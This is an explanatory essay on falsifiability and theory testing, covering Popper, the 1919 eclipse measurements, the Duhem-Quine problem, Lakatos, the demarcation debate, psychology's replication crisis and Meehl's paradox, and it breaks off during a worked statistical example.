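# Falsifiability, and how physics and evolutionary psychology test their claims

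## What makes a theory falsifiable

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the mark that separates scientific theories from all others. A falsifiable theory may well be true, since the word concerns only what the theory rules out.

Comparing physics with evolutionary psychology helps show what makes a theory falsifiable. Many theories in physics predict exact numbers that laboratories can check repeatedly. Evolutionary psychology explains features of the human mind, such as preferences in mates or fears of certain animals, by natural selection acting on ancestral populations. Its hypotheses concern functions that developed in the distant past, and nobody can rear a human population for thousands of generations to watch them evolve. Many people believe that physicists accept only testable theories and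 that evolutionary psychology can't be tested (Popper himself doubted for a time that Darwin's theory was testable). Whether these beliefs are right depends on what "testable" means.

### Einstein, Marx, Freud and Adler

Popper's *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), the text of a lecture he gave at Cambridge, describes how he came to his criterion in Vienna in the winter of 1919–20. The students he knew were excited by four theories: Einstein's theory of gravitation, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Admirers of the last three pointed to how much these theories explained. A Marxist, for example, found confirmation on every page of the newspaper, including in what it left out.

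Popper did voluntary work in Adler's clinics for working-class children. In 1919 he described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper joked that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. The joke implies that if Adler had interpreted every earlier case through the theory in the same way, none of them had supported it either, and they showed only that the theory could supply an interpretation.

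In Popper's best-known illustration, one man pushes a child into the water, meaning to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men suffered from feelings of inferiority. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory explains both men equally well, the first by repression and the second by sublimation (the redirection of an instinct into something admirable). Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory could not explain, and he concluded that this was a weakness of the theories, though it looked like a strength.

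In Popper's example, a theory that cannot predict which man will push a child into the water and which will jump in to save it could still be tested if it implied something about how often people of a certain kind do either. The physics of radioactive decay similarly gives a rate without predicting which atom will decay next. Popper's complaint was that Freud and Adler made no such predictions, though he allowed that much of what they had seen might one day find a place in a testable psychology.

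General relativity, the theory of gravitation that Einstein completed in 1915, implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by a definite amount. British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in May 1919. Popper wrote that if they had found the effect definitely absent, the theory would simply have been refuted. Few of his friends believed at the time that Einstein's theory was true, but Popper was impressed that an observation could have counted against it.

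### The criterion and its logic

He concluded from this that a statement or system of statements can rank as scientific only if it can conflict with possible, or conceivable, observations. The observations need only be conceivable, so nobody needs to have made them or even have the instruments to do so.

Popper meant falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else. He did not mean it as a test of meaning, which is how the Vienna Circle philosophers had used their rival criterion, verifiability. He thought that unfalsifiable ideas could be meaningful and valuable, and that some of them later become scientific. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of Copernicus's Sun-centred universe, which at first yielded no prediction that could have falsified it. It became scientific by Popper's standard once later astronomers worked out how to test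 it.

Falsifiability concerns refutation rather than proof because observations can contradict a universal statement but cannot prove it. "All swans are white" covers every swan there has ever been or will be, so even after a thousand white swans, a single black one would contradict it. More generally, if a theory T implies an observation O and O fails to occur, T is false. If O does occur, T may still be false, since false theories can also have true consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes this asymmetry between verifying and falsifying as the basis of Popper's whole account. The asymmetry is a logical relation between statements. To derive a real prediction, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, about instruments for example, and if the prediction fails, one of those may be wrong instead of the theory.

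A universal law is equivalent to a prohibition. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine." To specify what would violate such a prohibition, Popper introduced the "basic statement", a report that other observers can check, that some observable thing exists or happens at a particular place and time. "There is a raven in region k" is a basic statement, and so is "There is a perpetual motion machine in region k", which contradicts the conservation of energy. In the strict sense, a theory is falsifiable when at least one basic statement contradicts it.

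Basic statements are open to doubt because observers make mistakes and instruments drift. Anyone can demand a test of a basic statement, then a test of that test, without end. Popper accepted this and held that testing stops when scientists agree to accept some basic statement for the time being. He compared their agreement to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and evidence but may still be wrong.

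Statements that something exists have the opposite logic to universal ones. Finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no search could refute the claim, because a unicorn could always be somewhere else. One look could refute "there is a unicorn in this stable now" because it specifies a place and time. Some statements that look universal are also impossible to refute by searching. "Every disease has a cause" is about all diseases, but failing to find the cause of one disease does not contradict it. The claim that some undiscovered particle exists has this problem until physicists specify where it should show up, and so does the claim that a mental trait has some function, until a psychologist names the function.

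Probability statements raise a different problem. If a die lands on six with probability 1/6, a hundred sixes in a row has a probability of (1/6)¹⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero, so no finite run of throws strictly contradicts the claim. This matters for the falsifiability criterion because quantum physics and nearly all of psychology consist of claims about probabilities and averages. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis excluded them. The threshold is a matter of convention, so falsifying a statistical hypothesis always depends partly on a convention.

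A theory can be falsifiable in logic before anyone can test it in practice. General relativity implies that light climbing out of a gravitational field shifts towards the red, so an observation could in principle have contradicted it from the day Einstein published it. *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) dates the first unambiguous measurement of the shift to the 1960s. A falsifiable theory also need not be false. The claim that all swans are white is both, but the conservation of energy is falsifiable and has survived testing. A hypothesis counts as refuted when its predictions have failed clearly enough to give researchers reason to reject it, which usually takes more than one odd reading.

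### Degrees, corroboration and ad hoc changes

Some theories are more falsifiable than others. For example, one could claim that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends, that it bends inwards by between half an arcsecond and two arcseconds, or that it bends inwards by 1.75 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Each claim rules out everything the previous one does, and more. Popper measured a theory's content by how much it forbids. "Forbids" is a figure of speech here. In his notes on an extract published as *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories* (1962), the philosopher Norman Swartz explains it as being incompatible with great numbers of conceivable occurrences.

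The more a theory says, the less probable it is before testing, just as "it will rain tomorrow between three and four" is less probable than "it will rain tomorrow". Popper embraced this consequence, arguing that scientists who wanted only probable theories would do best to say almost nothing. His method of comparing how falsifiable two theories are works cleanly only when one theory rules out everything the other rules out, so it can't rank a theory of gravity against a theory of jealousy.

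When a theory survives a test that it could have failed, Popper called it corroborated. He wanted the test to be severe, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected a different result. He also denied that corroboration makes a theory true or even probably true, and many philosophers disagree with him about this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wesley Salmon questioned whether it would then be rational to rely on corroborated theories for prediction. Corroboration describes a theory's past performance, and countless untested rivals fit the same observations equally well. The objection is a good one, because engineers who trust a well-tested theory surely take the tests as a reason to expect it to keep working, and Popper did not mean "corroborated" to imply that.

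A determined defender can always save a theory from contrary evidence. Popper's example was Marxism, which began with testable predictions, including that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When it came in relatively undeveloped ones instead, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Swartz gives an example from Freud, the theory that childhood trauma causes adult neurosis. If a neurotic patient remembers no trauma, some adherents treat the missing memory as a sign of repression, so the theory fits whether or not the patient remembers any.

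An ad hoc change saves a theory from a failed prediction without adding a new testable claim. Popper accepted changes that do add one. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers attributed the irregular orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet. They could calculate where to look for it, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

### The 1919 eclipse

*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) lists on its first page the three possibilities that the observations were meant to distinguish. Gravity might have no effect on light. It might act on light as it acts on ordinary matter under Newton's law, in which case a star at the Sun's edge would appear displaced outwards by 0.87 arcseconds. Or general relativity might be right, and the displacement would be 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein had derived the smaller figure in 1911; the other half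 of the larger one comes from the curvature of space-time in his finished theory. That theory contained no adjustable number, so Einstein could not have tuned it to fit a clear result of 0.87 arcseconds.

Popper admitted in a footnote that classical physics could yield about half the bending of starlight that Einstein predicted. Some bending would therefore have been no great surprise, and the risky part of Einstein's prediction was the amount.

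To measure the deflection of starlight, astronomers had to photograph the stars around the eclipsed Sun, photograph the same stars at night when the Sun was elsewhere, and compare their positions on the glass plates. The shifts were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions. Arthur Eddington and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham went to the island of Principe, off West Africa. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil.

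The smaller Sobral telescope, with a 4-inch lens, produced seven good plates showing seven stars each. They gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, with a stated error of 0.12. They also provided a rough check on how the effect weakens with distance from the Sun. For the star with the largest expected shift, Einstein's theory predicted 0.88 arcseconds and the astronomers measured 1.02; for the star with the smallest, the figures were 0.32 and 0.20. At Principe, cloud spoiled all but two of sixteen plates, and Eddington got 1.61 with an error of 0.30. Plates from the larger Sobral telescope, an astrographic instrument designed for mapping wide fields of sky, gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, and the astronomers attached little weight to them.

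### Reading the results

The errors in the 1920 report are "probable errors", meaning that half of all results should fall within that distance of the true value. Scientists now use the standard deviation, or sigma (σ), which measures how widely results spread around their average. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of results lie within one sigma and about 95 per cent within two. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody converted the old errors by multiplying them by 1.48, which gives 0.18 for the 4-inch plates and, after rounding, 0.45 for Principe. If N measurements err independently, the uncertainty of their average is the spread of the single measurements divided by √N.

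A null hypothesis is a hypothesis that researchers put up for possible rejection, most often the hypothesis that there is no effect or no difference. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the actual one, if the null hypothesis is true. With Newton's 0.87 as the null hypothesis, the 4-inch result lies 1.98 − 0.87 = 1.11 arcseconds away, or about 6.2 sigma. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody did the same sum for each prediction:

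| Plates | Deflection ± 1σ | From Einstein (1.75) | From Newton (0.87) | From zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.28σ, p = 0.20 | 6.17σ, p < 0.001 | 11.0σ, p < 0.001 |
| Principe | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.31σ, p = 0.76 | 1.64σ, p = 0.10 | 3.58σ, p < 0.001 |

The 4-inch plates rule out Newton's value and are consistent with Einstein's. The Principe plates favour Einstein's value but don't rule out Newton's. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody say these levels are only indicative, because errors that shift every plate in the same direction don't follow a bell curve.

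P-values are easy to misread. For example, the Principe result has been described as "consistent with the Newtonian prediction with 10% probability". This means that if Newton was right, measurements of that quality would fall at least this far from his prediction about one time in ten. The wording makes it sound as if there were a one-in-ten chance that Newton was right, but a p-value alone isn't enough to work out how probable his theory is given the result.

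Statistical power is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. Suppose the astronomers had agreed to reject Newton's value at p < 0.05, which requires a result about two sigma away. At Principe, with a sigma of 0.45, they would have needed a deflection above roughly 1.75. If Einstein was right, they had an even chance of measuring one that large. For the 4-inch plates, the threshold was about 1.22 and the power exceeded 99 per cent. The failure to exclude Newton's value at Principe is therefore very weak evidence against Einstein.

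Effect size is how large a difference is, not how confident we can be that it exists. In the eclipse test, the two predictions differed by 0.88 arcseconds. Psychological scales rarely have natural units, so psychologists often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation among individuals. If two groups differ by 5 points on a questionnaire and the standard deviation within each group is 10, the effect size is 0.5. A trivial effect can have a tiny p-value if the sample is huge, and a large effect can go undetected if the sample is small.

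### The plates that Dyson set aside

Later critics focused on the astrographic plates. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the astronomers had thrown out data unfavourable to Einstein without good grounds, and blamed Eddington's bias.

The official reason for discounting the plates was poor focus. At three in the morning after the eclipse, the observers at Sobral developed four of them and found the stars blurred. They attributed this to the Sun heating the mirror that fed light to the telescope, and wrote that it seemed "doubtful whether much can be got from these plates". By July the instrument was back in focus, though nobody had adjusted it.

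Blur matters because of magnification. If the heated mirror changed the scale of the image slightly, the stars would move outwards on the plate, much as they do when light bends. The two effects differ in principle: bending is greatest near the Sun and a change of scale is greatest far from it. With poor images they are hard to separate. From the brightest stars, Dyson and colleagues obtained the relation

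α + 0.243e = 0.0435,

where α is the deflection and e the change of scale, both in units of the measuring instrument. That is one equation with two unknowns. Estimating e from the same blurred plates gives e = 0.082, and the deflection at the Sun's edge comes out at 0.93 arcseconds. If instead the mirror only blurred the images, e should be 0.020, the amount due to the atmosphere and the Earth's motion, and the deflection is 1.52. The same photographs lean towards Newton or towards Einstein according to what the mirror did.

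Archival evidence suggests that Eddington did not bias the analysis. The physicist Daniel Kennefick, in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), showed from letters and worksheets that Dyson's staff at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates, and that Eddington seems to have learnt the 4-inch result by post. Dyson was sceptical of relativity. In his first draft, he averaged the results from the two Sobral instruments and got 1.83, close to Einstein's figure, but Eddington objected that combining a discordant result with a good one was arbitrary. Kennefick added in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* (2009) that a 1979 reanalysis of the plates with modern methods appears to vindicate the astronomers' treatment of the data.

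Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also argue that the third set would have made no difference. Using Earman and Glymour's error of 0.48 for that set, they obtain a combined deflection of 1.82 ± 0.16, still 5.9 sigma from the Newtonian prediction. But this treats the spread among 18 separate values as the uncertainty of their average. If that spread were purely random, the uncertainty of the average would be 0.48/√18, or about 0.11. The astrographic plates would then outweigh the other two sets together, and the combined deflection would drop to roughly 1.2, between the two predictions, as Earman and Glymour had guessed.

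But then the two Sobral telescopes, photographing the same stars during the same five minutes, would disagree by about five sigma. At least one of them must have had a systematic error, which averaging can't remove. The case for setting aside the astrographic plates therefore rests on the problem with the mirror, which the observers had recorded three months before anyone at Greenwich measured any star positions.

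## Why a failed prediction does not settle the matter

When the astrographic plates from Sobral disagreed with general relativity, the astronomers had good reason to blame the mirror rather than the theory. Physicists nearly always face this kind of choice when a prediction fails, because they can rarely derive a prediction from a theory alone.

### The argument of Duhem and Quine

Let T be a theory, O an observation that it is supposed to predict, and A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions needed for the derivation. If T implied O by itself, the failure of O would show that T was false. What physicists usually have is

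(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If O fails, it follows only that

not (T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ),

which is equivalent to

(not T) or (not A₁) or (not A₂) or … or (not Aₙ).

When a prediction fails, at least one of the statements used to derive it is false, but logic alone doesn't show which one. For the Sobral plates, the theory being tested was general relativity, and one of the auxiliary assumptions was that the blurred star images gave a reliable estimate of the plates' scale.

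The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in the early 1900s, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using two optical experiments that many physicists considered decisive. Polarised light vibrates in a single direction, and the first experiment tested Franz Neumann's theory about which direction that was. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should form light and dark bands where it crossed the incoming beam. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's theory was consistent with the result if brightness depended instead on the potential energy of the vibrating medium.

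In the second experiment, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory, in which light consists of tiny projectiles, implied the opposite. Duhem thought that Foucault had refuted Newton's system as a whole, which included assumptions about how matter attracts the projectiles, but not the bare idea that light consists of particles. Physicists could have built a different particle theory to fit Foucault's result. Einstein revived the idea of particles of light in 1905, for other reasons. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

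The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, holding that people can keep any statement despite contrary experience if they change enough of their other beliefs, even by pleading hallucination or amending the laws of logic. Philosophers often speak of "the Duhem-Quine thesis", but Gillies treats the two men's claims as different, and Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's claim does not imply that every hypothesis can always be saved. I think Joy is right as a matter of logic. To save T, a physicist needs a replacement assumption that fits the new observation and everything else already known, and there may not be a credible one.

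Duhem thought physicists could still draw conclusions from a failed prediction, but he observed that blaming the theory is only as justified as the physicist's confidence in everything else he assumed when making the prediction.

A calculation shows how much that confidence matters. Suppose an astronomer gives a theory T a 90 per cent chance of being true and an auxiliary assumption A, independent of T, a 60 per cent chance. Together they imply an observation O, which does not occur. Suppose also that this failure is equally likely whenever at least one of the two is false. The chance that both were true was 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the failure rules that out, leaving 0.46. The chance that T was true and A false was 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The probability of T therefore falls from 90 per cent to 0.36/0.46, or 78 per cent, while the probability of A falls from 60 per cent to 13. Popper would have rejected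 the calculation, since he denied that evidence makes theories probable, but it explains why a failed prediction can reasonably reduce confidence in a trusted theory only slightly.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers had calculated that path from Newton's laws (T) and the assumption that no unknown body was pulling noticeably on Uranus (A). John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each kept T and gave up A. They worked backwards from the deviations to the position of an unseen planet that could cause them. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within about a degree (roughly twice the width of the full Moon) of Le Verrier's position.

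Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, and the pull of the other planets explains most but not all of this movement. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds a century, so it takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet or a group of smaller bodies was orbiting inside Mercury's path. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan and looked for it during eclipses and on dates when it should have crossed the face of the Sun. A few observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the unexplained 43 arcseconds without an extra planet, so this time the error was in T.

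Le Verrier's two proposals had the same logical form when he made them. Both replaced "there is no unknown planet" with "there is one". No search can refute that claim, or the claim that unicorns exist, until somebody specifies where to look. Norton (2025) makes a related point about Vulcan in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. The claim that a planet with a particular mass and orbit explains Mercury's motion is falsifiable. But it implies a weaker claim, that Newton's theory can explain the motion somehow, which is not falsifiable because there might always be an explanation that everyone has overlooked. Astronomers did try other explanations, including dust near the Sun and gravity that weakens with distance very slightly faster than in Newton's law.

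The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had found nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet, and kept Newton's theory. The search for Vulcan is close to the experiment Lakatos imagined, and it supports his view. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for more than half a century after Le Verrier reported the problem, and gave it up as the exact account of gravity only when they had a better one.

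### The neutrino

In 1930, measurements of beta decay seemed to contradict the conservation of energy. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron and loses a fixed amount of energy. If the electron carried all of that energy away, every electron from the same kind of decay should have the same energy. Physicists instead measured a continuous range of energies, up to a maximum. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is conserved only on average. Wolfgang Pauli kept the law but dropped the assumption that the nucleus emits only an electron. He proposed that it also emits a light particle with no electric charge, later named the neutrino, which carries away the rest of the energy.

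Pauli's proposal of the neutrino looked like an ad hoc change. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos interact with matter so rarely that there was no practical way to observe them. But the proposal also limited the energy of the electrons, which physicists could measure. If energy were conserved only on average, some electrons should come out with more energy than the nucleus had lost, whereas none could if each electron shared a fixed amount of energy with a neutrino. The measured energies stopped at a sharp maximum, as Pauli's proposal implied. Enrico Fermi then built the neutrino into a theory that also predicted the distribution of the electrons' energies below the maximum.

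Direct detection came in 1956, when Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines used a nuclear reactor, which produced antineutrinos (the neutrino's antiparticles) in far greater numbers than any source available in 1930. When an antineutrino strikes a proton, it can produce a neutron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle. The positron gives off a flash of radiation almost at once, and the neutron causes a second flash microseconds later when another nucleus absorbs it. Cowan and Reines looked for this pair of flashes. Bethe and Peierls had been right that the interaction was extremely rare, but they had not foreseen that reactors would supply enough particles to detect it.

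### Rules for changing a theory

Popper accepted that physicists can always blame an auxiliary assumption when a prediction fails. He therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should avoid ad hoc changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he eventually acknowledged that the falsifiability of statements alone can't separate science from non-science, because scientists can derive predictions from a theory only with the help of auxiliary assumptions. The distinction also depends on how the people who hold the theory behave.

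By this rule Vulcan was as acceptable a proposal as Neptune, since astronomers could work out where to look for either. The rule helps scientists decide which changes deserve a test, but not what to do when the test fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Popper did not expect nineteenth-century astronomers to abandon Newton over Mercury, especially when no rival theory gave the right answer. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that general relativity would simply have been refuted if the 1919 expeditions had found no bending of starlight, since physicists could have blamed the instruments.

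Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought Popper had misdescribed how scientists work. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that they spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they take a shared framework for granted and use it to solve puzzles. They usually treat an anomaly, an observation that doesn't fit the framework, as an unsolved puzzle. If every misfit were a reason to reject a theory, Kuhn argued, scientists would have to reject all theories at all times. A field enters a crisis when its members repeatedly fail to explain important anomalies, and even then they give up the old framework only when they have another to adopt. Mercury's orbit fits this account well, because physicists kept Newton's theory of gravity until they had general relativity to replace it. Kuhn's account mostly describes what scientists do, so it is less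 helpful for judging whether they are right to wait.

Lakatos tried to combine Kuhn's history with Popper's standards by appraising research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core", such as Newton's laws, which its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when predictions fail. It is progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate failures after the event. The discovery of Neptune was a success for Newton's programme, while the successive explanations of Mercury's orbit were signs of degeneration, at least in that part of astronomy.

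In *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy*, the psychologist Mark Rubin (2025) sets out what Lakatos required before a theory counts as falsified. A new theory must explain the evidence that supported the old one and make predictions that the old one makes improbable, and some of those predictions must succeed. General relativity met these conditions. It agrees almost exactly with Newton's theory where gravity is weak and speeds are low, and the 1919 eclipse results supported its new prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight. On this view, the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory only once general relativity was available to replace it.

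Lakatos gave no date by which scientists should abandon a degenerating programme. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that this makes the standard empty, because scientists can always wait a little longer. Lakatos set no deadline because a strict one could end a programme that was largely right. It would have ended the programme based on William Prout's 1815 suggestion that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious counterexample for a century, until chemists learnt that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

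Lakatos replied that people may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, and that journals and funders may refuse to support it. This answers only part of Feyerabend's objection. It gives funders a reason to prefer one programme to another, but it gives a committed researcher no way to tell when to stop. Lakatos's approach does at least require a record of which predictions came before the evidence and which explanations came after. Some evolutionary psychologists have used his scheme to defend their field.

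### Whether falsifiability separates science from pseudoscience

Popper's critics also attack falsifiability as a dividing line between science and non-science. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that a useful line needs a condition that everything scientific meets and nothing unscientific does. In his view, falsifiability lets in far too much, because astrologers, flat-Earthers and people searching for the Loch Ness monster all qualify as scientific if they name some observation that would change their minds. Even the evidence against astrology helps it qualify, because a doctrine that has failed its tests must be testable.

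Norton gives several examples of doctrines that can be tested. Nineteenth-century flat-Earthers drew the Earth as a disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice round its rim. On that map the southern tips of Africa and South America are much further apart than on a globe, so any ship that sails between them can test the theory. Dowsers, who claim to find underground water with a stick, also make testable predictions, and in 1986 a German ministry funded a test of 500 of them. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences declared that creation science could not be meaningfully tested. Creationists replied that a realistic Darwinian path to the rotating motor that drives some bacteria would refute them. In 2008 the Academy described such a path, and Norton observes that it was therefore falsifying a doctrine it had called untestable.

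The criterion also excludes respectable ideas. For most of the history of atomic theory, its supporters said that atoms were too small to detect. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale, but if space is infinite, they can answer any irregularity by appealing to a still larger scale. Norton's neatest example is an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen. No search of the universe could rule it out, yet atomic physics gives overwhelming evidence that there is no such element. (Norton thinks that the dispute over string theory, too, should be about evidence instead of falsifiability.)

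Popper can fairly answer some of these examples by saying that a metaphysical idea can become testable, as he himself said of atomism. But this doesn't address the missing element, where scientists have good evidence about a claim that is unfalsifiable in his strict sense. It also doesn't justify using "unfalsifiable" as an insult.

Laudan raised two objections to separating science from non-science by degree of testability, with physics rated highly testable and astrology only slightly. He argued that Popper's method of comparing theories can't rank relativity against astrology, and that even a perfect measure of testability would not show which theory to believe. The second objection is more important, since a precise prediction that has failed is more testable than a vague one that has succeeded.

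In *Popper, Falsification and Pseudoscience* (2023), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defends Popper by judging whether inquiries, rather than theories, are scientific. She argues that he never thought logical falsifiability was enough, and that astrology is unscientific because its defenders cling to it after it fails. She had already made this reply in *Popper on pseudoscience* (2015). For Mayo, a scientific inquiry must be able to find out why a prediction failed, and must not count a result as support for a claim if the method would probably have produced it even if the claim were false. She quotes the committees that investigated Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data. They wrote that a study must give facts that might refute a hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it.

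Mayo's standard deals with astrology much better than falsifiability does. It also does not condemn the astronomers who kept Newton's theory, since *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) allows scientists to use a falsified theory when nothing better is available. But unlike falsifiability, it does not sort theories into scientific and unscientific, because one laboratory can study a hypothesis carefully while another runs a worthless study of it. Anyone who adopts Mayo's standard therefore accepts much of Laudan's case, since he wanted people to ask whether a belief is well founded instead of whether it is scientific.

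Some decisions still seem to require a line between science and pseudoscience. Schools, for example, need criteria for keeping discredited teachings out of science lessons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* points out. But a school could exclude creationism because the evidence is against it, without first proving that it is untestable. Most philosophers who work on the question now agree that Popper's criterion fails to separate the two, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. Norton still finds the criterion useful as a warning sign. An unfalsifiable claim may be too remote from experience for any evidence to bear on it, or its supporters may have been explaining away the evidence against it.

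### Whether a failed replication refutes a theory

Psychologists face Duhem's problem whenever they repeat an experiment and get a different result. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported that it had repeated 100 psychology studies and rated only 39 per cent of the effects as replicated. Rubin argues that how much this should alarm people depends partly on their philosophy of science.

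His argument depends on the difference between a generalisation and a causal theory. A black swan contradicts "all swans are white" but not "being a swan causes whiteness", because something else, such as an unusual gene, may have interfered. To test the causal theory, T, researchers must add a clause, C, that no other relevant factor is at work. The prediction follows from T and C together, so if it fails, C may be false rather than T. Most psychological theories are causal, so on Rubin's reading of Lakatos a failed replication can contradict a particular hypothesis without contradicting the theory behind it.

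Researchers can conclude from the failure that the original result was a false positive, produced by chance or poor methods. Or they can propose a hidden moderator, a difference between the two studies that changed the effect, such as the participants' age or culture. Some researchers avoid the choice by accepting C for the duration of the test. Rubin objects that this is inconsistent, because they assume that no other factors matter while their colleagues study other factors that do.

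Rubin is right about the logic but concludes too much from it. He argues that even many failed replications should lower confidence only in a programme's progress, not in its hard core. Brian Earp and David Trafimow had argued that repeated failures by different researchers should gradually reduce confidence in the original finding. The earlier calculation suggests that confidence in the theory should fall as well. If T starts at 90 per cent and fails three tests, each relying on a different auxiliary assumption that is 60 per cent likely to be true, its probability falls to 78, then 59, then 37 per cent. A false auxiliary assumption could explain each failure, but as failures accumulate, it becomes less likely that all those assumptions are false.

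Rubin also rejects a proposal by Rolf Zwaan and colleagues that replications can help distinguish progressive programmes from degenerating ones, arguing that Lakatos cared about new predictions. But a new prediction counts in a programme's favour only if it came true, and it did not if the original result was a false positive. Repeating the study is one of the best ways to check. A proposed hidden moderator needs testing too, just as Vulcan did. If psychologists think an effect disappeared because the second group of participants was older, they can run the experiment with younger and older people and see whether the effect returns only in the younger group. If they propose a new moderator after every failure and the effect never returns, their programme is degenerating by Lakatos's standard.

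## Why a successful prediction counts for more in physics than in psychology

Repeating an experiment helps to establish that an effect is real, but how much the effect supports the theory that predicted it depends on how likely the effect would have been if the theory were false. Few false theories would give the right number for the bending of starlight, but a psychologist who predicts only that one group will score higher than another can easily be right by luck.

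### Meehl's paradox

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that improving an experiment makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier to pass in psychology.

A physical theory usually predicts a number, and it passes if the measured value agrees with that number to within the experimental error. Halving the error halves the range of results that count as agreement. A psychological theory more often predicts a direction, for example that girls will score higher than boys on some test. The null hypothesis is then that girls score the same or lower, and researchers count the theory as corroborated if they can reject the null hypothesis. Null hypotheses are easier to reject with a more precise experiment, so more theories pass.

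This is a problem if the null hypothesis is rarely true, and Meehl argued that two groups of people hardly ever have exactly the same average on anything. He expected even the speed at which schoolchildren name colours to differ with their fathers' religion. Religion goes with social class, and class goes with vocabulary and the wish to please teachers, both of which could affect the task. The averages would be equal only if every such influence were equal or the influences cancelled out exactly. Meehl thought the same was true, to a smaller degree, when researchers assign people to groups at random. He was confident that a large enough experiment would show a difference in colour naming between hungry and well-fed people, because hunger changes how alert they are.

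He then imagined two urns, one full of theories and the other full of experiments. Someone draws a theory and an experiment at random and pretends that the theory predicts a higher score for whichever group is labelled "experimental". The theory has no connection with the experiment, but some difference between the groups nearly always exists, so the prediction is right half the time. A crude experiment will miss many of these differences. As experiments improve, the proportion of worthless theories that pass rises towards one half.

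### Working both cases

Suppose that two groups really differ by 0.1 standard deviations, and that the theory has nothing to do with the difference, so it gets the direction right half the time. The researchers use a one-sided 5 per cent test, which means that the theory passes if the measured difference is in the predicted direction and more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. (The standard error is the uncertainty of the measured difference. With n people in each group it is √(2/n) standard deviations.)

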